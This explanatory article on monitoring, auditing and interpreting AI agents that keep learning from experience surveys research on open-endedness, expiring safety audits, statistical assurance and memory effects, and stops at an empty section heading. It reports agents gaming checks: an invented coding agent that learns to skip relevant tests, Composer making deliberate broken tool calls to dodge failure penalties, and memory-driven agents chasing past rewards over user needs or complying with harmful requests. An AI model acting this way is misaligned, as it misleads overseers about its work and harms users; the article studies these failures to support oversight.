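# Interpreting and monitoring AI agents that keep learning from their own experience

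## Agents that learn from experience, and what makes a system open-ended

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, opening a web page or editing a file, and using each result to choose its next step. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. In the simplest arrangement, the agent stays the same until the developer replaces its model, some months after release. An agent that learns from experience also changes while in use, in response to what happens to it. It may adjust its network's weights (the numbers set by training), or it may write notes, build tools and revise its own procedures.

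People responsible for such agents want to know what the agents are doing and why. Monitoring means watching a running system and raising an alarm when something looks wrong. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computation. Both get harder when the agent keeps changing, and harder still when it keeps producing behaviour that nobody has seen before.

### The learning loop

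Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as a bundle of four parts, any of which can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

- M is the language model with its weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them, and trains on the results.
- mem is the memory. A system called AgentNet saves past attempts, failures included, and puts the relevant ones in front of the model when a new task arrives.
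- T is the set of tools, meaning programs the agent can call. It can write these itself or pick them up from public code repositories.
- W is the workflow: the order of steps, or the division of labour where several agents work together. A system called AFlow writes the workflow as code and searches for versions that do better when run.

Faced with a task, the agent produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ), in which states s alternate with actions a. For an agent built on a language model, the trajectory also includes the reasoning it writes along the way. Then feedback r arrives, either from the environment (a test passes) or from the agent's critique of its own work. An update function f closes the loop:

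θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The function may change one part or all four. Over a series of tasks the rule becomes θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), so an agent starting its fiftieth task reflects its experience of the previous forty-nine. Designers choose f to maximise the sum of a utility u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks. This utility usually measures performance, and it accounts for safety only if someone includes safety in its definition.

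The formula is useful because it describes adding a line to a notes file and retraining a network in the same way, as changes to θ. It doesn't predict what f will do.

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent its first task, which is to fix a bug in how a program formats dates. The agent fixes it, but the project's test suite hangs on a group of tests that contact an outside server. The agent reruns the suite with an option that skips these network tests. The remaining tests pass, the feedback is positive, and f adds a note to memory: "If the suite hangs, skip the network tests." Skipping them was reasonable here because date formatting has nothing to do with the network. The agent has gone from (M, mem₀, T₀, W₀) to (M, mem₁, T₀, W₀).

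The second task is to change the layout of a report. The agent retrieves its note before any test hangs, so it skips the network tests and finishes much faster. The feedback is positive again, and f packages the habit as a small script, quick_test, which changes T₀ to T₁.

For the third task, the developer wants new login code, which does talk to a server. The agent calls quick_test, which passes because the tests that would have exposed a fault in the login code never ran. After this third success, f changes W₀ to W₁ by rewriting the agent's checklist so that quick_test replaces the full suite before every submission.

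M never changed. Nobody attacked the agent, and every update followed a success. Anyone who had tried the agent on the login task at the outset would have seen it start the full suite. Shao and colleagues call such harmful change misevolution, and they found cases of it along all four routes. If the developer also trained the model on these three trajectories, M itself could learn the habit, and deleting the note would not remove it.

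### Silver and Sutton's four features

The loop covers both agents that learn a little from their own experience and agents that learn nearly everything from it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), expect the field to move towards the second kind. They argue that high-quality human data is running out and can't contain discoveries that no human has made. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

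They expect four features of experiential agents. The first is a long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices might follow sleep and activity for months and adapt its advice. A single step may bring no benefit, or even do harm in the short run, and still serve the long-term goal, which makes it harder to judge actions one at a time.

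The agent's actions and observations are also grounded in the world. It acts and observes through code, software interfaces, sensors or a robotic arm in a laboratory, and text exchanged with a user becomes only one of several channels.

Silver and Sutton also want to base rewards on measured consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, resting heart rate for a fitness agent, or carbon dioxide levels for a climate science agent. Today a human rater often judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, which limits the agent to what the rater can appreciate. To keep users in control, Silver and Sutton sketch a second neural network that combines such measurements into a reward according to the user's stated goal, and that is then corrected based on how satisfied the user is.

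The last feature is reasoning that can go beyond human terms. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for computation, and they expect self-learning systems to find others, perhaps symbolic or continuous ones. They also want agents to plan with a world model, which learns to predict what each action will do.

Their essay is a forecast by two advocates and reports no experiments. The invented coding agent already has grounded actions, a grounded reward (the test result) and a modest stream of experience, but it reasons in English. So the fourth feature, how an agent reasons, would make the most difference to people trying to interpret agents. Silver and Sutton concede that leaving human data and human modes of thinking behind "may also make future AI systems harder to interpret". They add that long autonomous runs give people fewer chances to step in.

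They also describe some safety benefits that weigh against this. A learning agent could notice that its behaviour alarms people and adjust. Developers could gradually correct a misaligned reward. Physical experiments take time, which may slow self-improvement. Correcting the reward seems to me the weakest of these benefits, because trial and error corrects only the errors that show up in feedback, and none of the errors in the coding agent's three tasks did.

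### A formal definition of open-endedness

Open-endedness requires more than learning from experience, since an agent can learn for a week and then settle into a routine. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the term relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, …, which can be anything it makes, such as an action sequence, a program, a proof or a new version of itself. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model that predicts later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly that model predicts artifact number T, where T is a position in the sequence, not the tool set. E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable.

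Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Under the first condition, novelty, the observer's knowledge is fixed at time t, and for every future artifact there is a later one that the observer will predict worse. Under the second, learnability, the observer keeps watching, and a longer history always improves the prediction. For example, if an engineer studies a coding agent through March and then stops, novelty means that however badly she predicts its work in April, she will do worse at some later date, and worse again after that. Learnability means that a colleague who kept studying the agent until June will predict its work in July better than she does.

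Hughes and colleagues show why both conditions are necessary with two examples of a television that isn't open-ended. The first displays uniform random noise. It is learnable, because the observer's model approaches the uniform distribution, but after the model gets there, only irreducible randomness remains and the observer finds nothing new. The second has a remote control that occasionally switches it to an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history doesn't help the observer predict it.

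Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as much as on the system. In another of their illustrations, a machine keeps designing aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but learns nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and learns, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge understands everything and is never surprised. Open-endedness also depends on the choice of loss, which determines which aspects of an artifact count. The three tasks would have been dull to an observer who predicts only whether the coding agent's work will pass its tests, but not to one who predicts which tests the agent will run.

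Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. They call it narrow because it only plays Go. Its artifacts are the successive policies (ways of choosing moves) that it produced during training. These policies were novel to experts because they led to moves that experts would rarely have played. They were also learnable, because people who study AlphaGo's play win more often against it. Further training then produced policies that beat even those people.

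AdA is an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. A curriculum kept selecting tasks the agent could still learn from, and successive versions of the agent acquired abilities that a human observer would not have foreseen. The novelty began to level off after about a month of training because the task space was not rich enough and the network not large enough to sustain it. Hughes and colleagues therefore call AdA finitely open-ended over that time horizon.

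Language models trained on a fixed dataset don't meet the definition for any observer able to model that dataset, because a fixed distribution eventually stops surprising such an observer. Hughes and colleagues see two gaps in this argument. Developers retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions, and a model's behaviour also depends on the text in its context. An update function f can use either route, by retraining M or by writing to a memory that M later reads in its context. How long a given agent then stays novel is an empirical question, and AdA's plateau is a reason not to assume it will be years.

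These examples are arguments in a position paper, and no one measured ℓ for an actual observer of AlphaGo or AdA. The definition is still precise enough to pose a problem for anyone who hopes to certify a system only once. When artifacts become too complex for people to follow, a longer history stops helping them, and by the definition the system is no longer open-ended for them, even if it keeps producing new artifacts.

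### A fixed reward or no fixed objective

The definition depends only on the artifacts a system produces, so it includes systems that work very differently inside. AlphaGo's only reward throughout was for winning the game. Only its methods were surprising, because people knew that every move was meant to help it win, even when they couldn't explain the move.

POET, another example from Hughes and colleagues, has no such end point. It trains a population of agents, each paired with a simulated environment, and keeps mutating the environments to find hard ones that reveal differences in the agents' abilities. It sometimes moves an agent into a different environment. Some agents solve environments that direct training could not, because what they learned in another environment helped. The designers did not specify in advance which environments would arise or which skills would matter.

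People overseeing an agent with a fixed reward can compare what the reward measures with what they wanted, and repair it when the agent exploits the gap, but a search with no fixed objective may leave them nothing comparable to repair. Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective and are "increasingly unpredictable by design". They consider steering such a system while keeping it open-ended an unsolved problem.

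Many systems fall in between. AdA earned rewards within each task while an automatic curriculum picked the tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, uses a language model to propose its next goals and stores each verified skill in a library, without changing any weights. The most useful question about a particular agent is probably who chooses its next goal. The commercial agents of 2026 still mostly get their goals from a user and their rewards or tests from the developer.

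### How far deployed agents learn between releases

By November 2026, learning through memory and files is an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, describes notes that persist across runs of an agent and are stored on the developer's own infrastructure. In September 2025, Anthropic gave the example of a coding agent that clears old test results from its context but keeps its debugging insights and design decisions.

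A newer post, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), adds a process that developers call dreaming, in which the model reviews its records offline, corrects mistakes and reorganises its notes. The post's definition of memory excludes changes to the weights, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). On a benchmark of questions about a database, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. In the video game Pokémon Red, Claude noted down the wrong location for a building and kept getting lost until an offline review checked the note against the raw session log. The false note repeatedly misled the agent, much as the coding agent's note about hanging tests did. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the scores measure task success, not safety.

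Shivam's *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge* describes similar research at Google and Microsoft, which turns records of finished tasks into procedures or into simulators for trying out new strategies. Neither requires changing the underlying model.

At least one commercial product, the code editor Cursor, also uses live data to update a model's weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor's developers do this for its coding model, Composer. They collect billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. They turn the users' reactions into reward signals, adjust all the weights, run a set of tests on the new checkpoint, and release it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may work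 with several versions in a day. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reported needing only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and gather the data for the next training step.

Composer also shows that a fixed reward can produce unintended behaviour. The team initially threw out training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward never penalised code it hadn't written. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, because real users complain where a benchmark would record a higher score. That seems right for failures that users can see,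 but a skipped test that leaves a fault in the login code might go unnoticed for months.

In Composer's case, f is a pipeline that a company runs on one shared model. People choose the reward, and the company tests each release. According to public accounts, agents that update their own weights from their own experience are still at the research stage. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers one such method, which Google Research presented on 27 October 2026. During a scheduled "sleep" phase, the model moves what it learned during use into long-term weights, then trains on examples it generates. The architecture stays fixed, and humans set the training rules. The article describes the method's use in products only as a possibility.

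Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, writes that external memory is easier to inspect, correct and roll back, while weight updates may build more general skills. He cites an experiment in which training raised a small model's success rate on unseen puzzles from about 18% to 62%, though part of the gain came from learning to use the agent software. In another case he describes, an agent had stored the right rule for a recurring puzzle, but the rule reached the model on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it would have helped. An inspector who reads a memory file therefore learns what the agent could recall, which may be much more than what it acts on.

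### Terms for watching and examining agents

Suppose a company wants to catch the coding agent's habit of skipping tests. It could audit the agent before release by giving it a batch of login tasks and checking the results. An audit is an examination at one time that is meant to support a claim about later safety. The company could also use a monitor, which is a person or program that checks a running system. For example, a second language model could read every trajectory and alert an engineer when a relevant test is missing. A monitor that flags everything is useless, so researchers report the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases flagged. They also report AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

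A monitor may be able to read a model's chain of thought as well as its actions. The chain of thought is the text the model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers. In its chain of thought, the coding agent might write that the network tests are slow and can wait. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour from the material it has access to.

The remaining terms concern the inside of the network. Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as harmful intent, using examples of that property. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, so they don't have to name the concept beforehand.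 Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what changed inside. For Composer, those versions might be five hours apart. For the invented coding agent, diffing M would find no change, because the shortcut is stored in a note, a script and a checklist.

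## Why a safety audit of an open-ended system expires

Before its first task, the invented coding agent would have passed an audit on login code, because it would have run the full test suite. After three ordinary successes, it would have failed the same audit. The first result would have been correct at the time, but the agent then changed. If an agent changes for a week and then settles, the company can repeat the audit and rely on the new result. An open-ended system, which stays both novel and learnable to its observer, keeps changing, so the new result would expire too.

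*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) bases a general argument on this difficulty. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own. A revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

### The argument

Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks systematically, even when an open-ended system produces new artifacts. Engineers often define a safety failure as a departure from intended behaviour, but Sheth and colleagues think that definition doesn't work for open-ended systems, because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system whose outputs nobody specified. Under their definition, a system becomes unsafe once people can no longer assess its risks, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

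An observer at time t has seen the artifacts X₁ to Xₜ and has to judge risk from what she has learned so far. Write ρₜ(X) for her estimate of the risk of artifact X, and c for the highest risk she will accept. Certification then fails over time when

ρₜ(X_T) ≤ c, but ρₜ(X_T′) > c for some later T′ > T.

One artifact can pass a safety audit while a later one from the same system exceeds the threshold. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that produces scientific discoveries, one of which could be the recipe for a dangerous virus. The people who start the system can't foresee what it will discover later, so they can't say whether those discoveries will be safe.

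Sheth and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The first is that novelty guarantees that some later artifact will be harder to predict. The second is that open-ended systems lack the reward function that makes ordinary reinforcement learning partly predictable. Anyone who knows the reward function knows that high-scoring trajectories are more likely than low-scoring ones. The second reason applies much better to POET, which had no end point, than to AlphaGo, which had the same reward throughout. Yet they adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which includes AlphaGo.

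They make a similar argument about alignment, the match between a system's goals and its designers' goals. An open-ended system's goals can change during its lifetime, so a test of its alignment goes out of date. Well-aligned components may also interact badly, for instance when competition pushes agents to harm each other although none intended to.

### Where novelty alone is not enough

The novelty condition concerns how well an observer predicts an artifact, so harmless artifacts can meet it, such as chess moves that surprise grandmasters. Showing that an artifact could cause harm requires a further premise about what it can affect, and that premise holds for a virus recipe but not for a chess move. Sheth and colleagues concede part of this point when they say that a failure to certify alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

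Even if estimated risk rose and fell exactly with the observer's prediction loss, novelty wouldn't guarantee that any artifact crosses the threshold. Novelty requires only that for each artifact, a later one is harder to predict. The losses could run 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. If the threshold corresponds to a loss of 1.2, every artifact passes. The formula therefore describes one way certification can fail, but doesn't establish whether it will fail for a given system.

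There is also a mistake in the mathematics, although it does limited damage. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss on an artifact means that the observer gave it a higher probability. For a single artifact and the usual logarithmic loss, −ln P, this is true. They then apply it to averages, and conclude from a higher expected loss that the expected probability must be lower. Two observers show why this doesn't follow:

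- A cautious observer gives probability 0.5 to every artifact that arrives. Her loss is always −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and her mean probability is 0.5.
- A confident observer gives probability 1 to the artifact that arrives in 60% of cases, and 0.01 in the other 40%. His mean loss is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4.61, or about 1.84. His mean probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604.

The confident observer has both the higher loss and the higher mean probability, because logarithmic loss is very high when a confident prediction is wrong. Sheth and colleagues could repair the step by measuring unpredictability as expected loss, but their claim would then only restate the novelty condition. For an auditor, the averages matter less than the 40% of artifacts to which the confident observer gave very little probability, because the harmful ones may be among them.

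Learnability adds a more important qualification. The certification formula has the same subscript t on both sides, so it describes an audit that nobody renews, in which an observer judges both artifacts with the same knowledge. An observer who keeps watching will have a better model by the time X_T′ arrives.

How much renewal helps depends on how fast the system changes, and the definition sets no rate. Suppose a steady system has ℓ(t, T) = T − t, so that the loss equals the number of artifacts since the observer last looked, and an accelerating system has ℓ(t, T) = T − t/2. Both are novel, because the loss keeps growing with T for a fixed t, and both are learnable, because a larger t always reduces the loss. An observer who has studied as much as possible has seen every artifact up to the previous one, so t = T − 1. Her loss on the steady system is always 1. On the accelerating system it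 is (T + 1)/2, which grows from 5.5 at the tenth artifact to 50.5 at the hundredth, even though each artifact she studies reduces it.

Nobody has measured such curves for real systems, but Cursor's five-hour release cycle for Composer gives an idea of the pace. An audit that took two days would describe a version about nine releases old. Successive checkpoints probably differ very little, and there is no evidence that Composer is open-ended. But to audit the version its users have, a company would need to finish within hours.

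### Unpredictable actions and predictable limits

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues for the stronger claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than anyone.

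The proof covers only superintelligence and only exact prediction. It also equates predicting a decision with being able to reach it unaided. But an engineer could run a copy of the system and read off its decision without being as smart as the system. This wouldn't help much if the original learns from events that the copy never encounters.

Yampolskiy's own examples suggest that an auditor can still predict a system's goal without predicting its individual actions. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, did not know which moves their programs would make, but could predict that the programs would try to win. He also cites people who think that much remains predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposes ruling out whatever the laws of physics exclude. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes are predictable on a coarser scale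 even when their details can be predicted only by running them step by step. Yampolskiy accepts that such predictions are possible, and concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can make it safer.

An auditor can often guarantee limits on what an agent can do without predicting its actions. Suppose the coding agent runs on a machine with no network connection and only a copy of the customer database. Whatever program it writes, it can't send the records to anyone or delete the originals. This stays true when the agent rewrites its memory, tools, workflow or weights, as long as it can't change the machine's settings. But such limits can also expire. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of robots, where a guard that engineers validated for one controller holds only for that controller, and a new gripper can make previously safe behaviour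 unsafe. Some properties also have no such limit to rely on. For example, restricting the machine's connections doesn't ensure that the login code is correct.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) draw on the study of artificial life to ask whether open-ended systems have predictable features of their own. They describe a tension between creativity and control. The designer of an open-ended search chooses incentives and an environment, much as a regulator does for an economy, but does not specify what the search will produce.

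A designer's intentions can get lost at two points. The incentives she writes down are only a guess about what will lead to the results she wants, and the agents that emerge may pursue goals that differ from those incentives. Evolution, for example, favoured survival and reproduction, but produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard such divergence as always bad. They think much of what people value came from outgrowing evolution's incentives, which is one reason strict top-down control is hard to reconcile with open-ended search.

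Small changes to the starting conditions may spread unpredictably through such a search, but many different runs may also converge on the same higher-level regularities. The biological evidence that Ecoffet and colleagues collect is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, whereas the cane toads that people released in Australia to solve a particular problem failed to solve it and caused ecological havoc. One difference is that the breeders could inspect each generation and select again, while nobody could recall the toads. If that difference explains the outcomes, it favours repeated checks over a single audit. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and leave open whether the tension can be resolved.

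### What 10,000 clean episodes establish

Statistics seems to offer a way around prediction. The auditor runs the agent on many tasks, counts what happens and infers a rate.

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 episodes and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/10,000, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most about 0.03%. But she cannot rule out a rate that high, which would produce an average of 30 harmful episodes in the next 100,000.

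*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the same calculation to the common practice of letting an agent act alone after a run of approved actions. After ten clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. Those runs also measure the failure rate while a person is reviewing the agent's work, but the operator needs to know the rate without review.

Clean results can still be strong evidence against common harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Clean results provide very little evidence about rare harms. For example, a clean record on 520 prompts lowers the odds that a system does harm once in 1,000 trials, rather than once in 2,000, by only 23%. In both cases, the reader needs to know the number of trials.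 *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% without a denominator can't support a guarantee.

To estimate how much of the agent's behaviour she has yet to see, which the rule of three doesn't do, the auditor can sort the 10,000 episodes into kinds of behaviour and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. If there are 40, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode is of an unseen kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, so she should expect about four unfamiliar episodes in the next thousand. The estimate treats each of the 10,000 episodes as equally likely to have come last, and 40 of them would have been new to her in that position because no other episode was of their kind.

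Unfamiliar need not mean harmful. If no more than 0.03% of all episodes do harm and 0.4% are of unseen kinds, then at most about one in thirteen of the unfamiliar episodes is harmful. (This is rough, since it compares an upper bound with an estimate.)

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to failures that a developer hasn't yet seen. In practice, a developer checks the results repeatedly and stops testing when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks and whenever she stops. On SWE-Chat, a dataset of real coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound with a simple correction for repeated checks.

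They also prove that the probability of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. This describes roughly the opposite of an open-ended system, because the proof assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution and that the same system performs all of them. Li and colleagues extend the method to test tasks that differ from those in deployment, as long as the developer knows how they differ. The extension accounts for changes in the tasks, but not for changes in how a learning agent handles a given task.

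### When the agent changes after the test

Suppose the coding agent writes its quick_test script the day after the 10,000 clean episodes, and the shortcut lets a harmful fault through in one task out of 200. The next 100,000 tasks will then include about 500 harmful episodes. The auditor's upper limit was 30, which was correct for the agent without the script. A larger test would not have helped, because the auditor could learn nothing about the script from even a million clean episodes recorded before it existed.

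If the agent learns during the test, its episodes aren't independent trials, because a single note it writes may influence the next thousand. A test of 10,000 episodes may therefore provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent trials. The measured harm rate is also an average over many versions of the agent, but users will only interact with the last one.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that violating a theorem's conditions voids the certificate without showing that the conclusion is false. A broken assumption is therefore not evidence that the agent is dangerous, and the agent may have become safer since the audit. Whether experience tends to make agents more harmful is an empirical question.

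*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined consistently even when agents learned from benign experience, in both web tasks and embodied ones (where an agent acts in a physical or simulated space). Giving the agents records of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but made them refuse too often. These experiments ran for at most 800 steps of self-modification, so they don't show whether the decline eventually stops. In the controlled experiments of *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), failures occurred without poisoned memories or malicious instructions, even though the agents were prompted to preserve authorisation. These results don't show that decline is inevitable, and neither study was designed to test agents that meet the formal definition of open-endedness. But a company that lets its agent learn has little reason to assume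 that the agent is still at least as safe as an old test indicated.

An open-ended system could test each update before accepting it. But according to *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), validation when an update was chosen agreed with results on later, unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Accepting updates more cautiously led to fewer observed regressions but did not make the judgements more accurate.

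Repeated audits also raise the chance of a wrong pass. Suppose each audit has a 5% chance of passing an agent that should fail. Over 20 independent audits of such agents, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *SGM* (2025), which proposes a statistical gate for self-modifying systems, warns that starting each certification with a fresh risk budget does not preserve the original guarantee over the system's lifetime. Individual audits need to be stricter if the guarantee is to cover the agent's whole working life rather than only its current version.

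### Tracing a change to its cause

Sheth and colleagues expect it to be unusually hard to determine what caused an incident in an open-ended system and whether it will happen again. Runs are difficult to reproduce because no explicit objective guides them and nobody can fully recreate the feedback and internal states along the way. Causes are also difficult to isolate. Investigators normally change one thing and compare the results, but in an open-ended run a small early change can alter everything that follows, and its effects mix with those of chance.

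For example, an engineer might ask whether the coding agent would still have skipped the login tests if the test suite had not hung during the first task. She could restore the agent's original state, fix the hanging tests and repeat all three tasks. But the language model's output is partly random, so a single rerun couldn't show whether the fix caused any change in behavior. She could estimate how often the agent skips the login tests with and without the hang by running the three tasks fifty times each way.

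Ecoffet and colleagues propose a similar experiment for open-ended search, in which researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy it, continue the copies with different random seeds and measure how far they diverge. If nearly every copy of the coding agent developed quick_test, the engineer would look for the cause in the incentives or history that the copies share. If only one copy in fifty did, chance would have played a large part.

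So the claim about traceability seems too broad. An operator can save an agent's memory, tools, workflow and weights after every task, which makes an agent that learns in a simulator fairly easy to rerun. The claim is much stronger for an agent that has worked with live users for a year, because the users can't repeat their requests and reactions as if for the first time. It is even stronger when agents pass skills to each other or build their successors. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists attributing risks across such systems as an open problem.

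### Safety, speed and novelty

If repeated checks take time, a system that keeps producing new things must either wait for them or produce things that haven't been checked. Sheth and colleagues describe this as an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed (the rate at which the system generates artifacts) and novelty (how original those artifacts are), in which improving any two necessarily degrades the third. They call the trade-off structural and want designers to state openly how they have chosen to balance it. Game designers might accept weaker safety guarantees for more novelty, while drug discovery might need slower exploration.

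The only evidence Sheth and colleagues give is the example of OpenClaw, an agent whose users share add-on skills through a registry called ClawHub. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users, and the registry grew to over 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in ClawHub. Sheth and colleagues suggest that capabilities grew faster than the safety mechanisms around them.

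That may be right, but it doesn't establish a trilemma. The argument includes no derivation and no measurements of the three quantities against each other. The figures aren't compared with those for a slower registry, or for an equally fast one with less inventive skills, so they don't show how many of the vulnerabilities were due to speed or novelty. "Necessarily" also looks too strong, because a better automatic checker could catch more faults per hour without slowing the system or making its products less original.

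It is easier to defend the weaker claim that speed, safety and novelty trade off when review capacity is fixed. Suppose reviewers can check 100 unfamiliar skills a day and developers submit 300. The reviewers could admit 100 and keep the rest waiting, which reduces speed. They could admit all 300 and leave 200 unchecked, which reduces safety. Or they could accept only skills that closely resemble approved ones, which they can check three times as fast, but this reduces novelty. Tripling the number of reviewers would remove the trade-off, at least until submissions grew again.

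*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues for a different three-way limit, using theory and experiments. It claims that a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety, because information about safety constraints decays when the agents learn only within a closed loop. This result doesn't involve speed or novelty, so it doesn't confirm the triangle. It also doesn't cover most commercial agents, which aren't completely isolated because they receive input from users and developers every day. The invented coding agent received its developer's test results after every task, but once it was skipping the network tests, those results no longer contained any information about network faults.

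## How memory, tools and weights change an agent's behaviour, and how to inspect them

The hypothetical coding agent recorded its shortcut in a note, a script and a checklist, so an engineer who doubted its test results could have read all three. Whether reading such files is enough depends on how experience changes an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues separately studied the effects of learning in weights, memory, tools and workflow.

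### Weights

Shao and colleagues trained two variants of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, for 200 steps using Absolute-Zero, the method based on coding tasks that the model generates. Every 10 steps, they measured how often the model responded safely to harmful requests from HarmBench. The rate trended downwards over the run, so no single bad step explains the decline.

They also compared models before and after training. Safety fell in every Absolute-Zero model they tested, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained with AgentGen, which generates its own environments and planning tasks. SEAgent operates a computer and practises on tasks built around its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

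Shao and colleagues report that safety declined even when the self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful, so a reviewer could have approved every example and still ended up with a less safe model. However, several of the models were small base models without the safety training that commercial assistants receive, so the size of the decline may be different in those assistants.

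### Memory

The memory experiment used a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Shao and colleagues used it to run SE-Agent (unrelated to SEAgent), a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. The agent worked through a benchmark of real software bugs for three rounds. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code (the attack success rate) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests.

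The weights were identical in both conditions, so the text in the context caused the difference. Which property of the text was responsible is less clear, because the experiment compared no strategies with all of them. A long passage of any coding advice might also have made the model more willing to write code.

In a second test, Shao and colleagues checked whether agents repeat actions that earned praise. They wrote 40 short histories of past actions and feedback for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a new query. With these histories in memory, leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well before over what the user or the company needed in more than 60% of cases, but they never did so without memory. For example, a customer service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for, and a medical agent whose history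 showed successful reassurance suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

The researchers wrote those histories by hand, so the test shows that models will copy a bad habit, but not how often they acquire one. A simulation of 100 customer conversations with Qwen2.5-72B comes closer to testing that. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then deteriorated abruptly. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. This was one run with ten test queries at each check, but it suggests that a single event in memory can change an agent's behaviour, whereas self-training changed it gradually.

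### Tools and workflow

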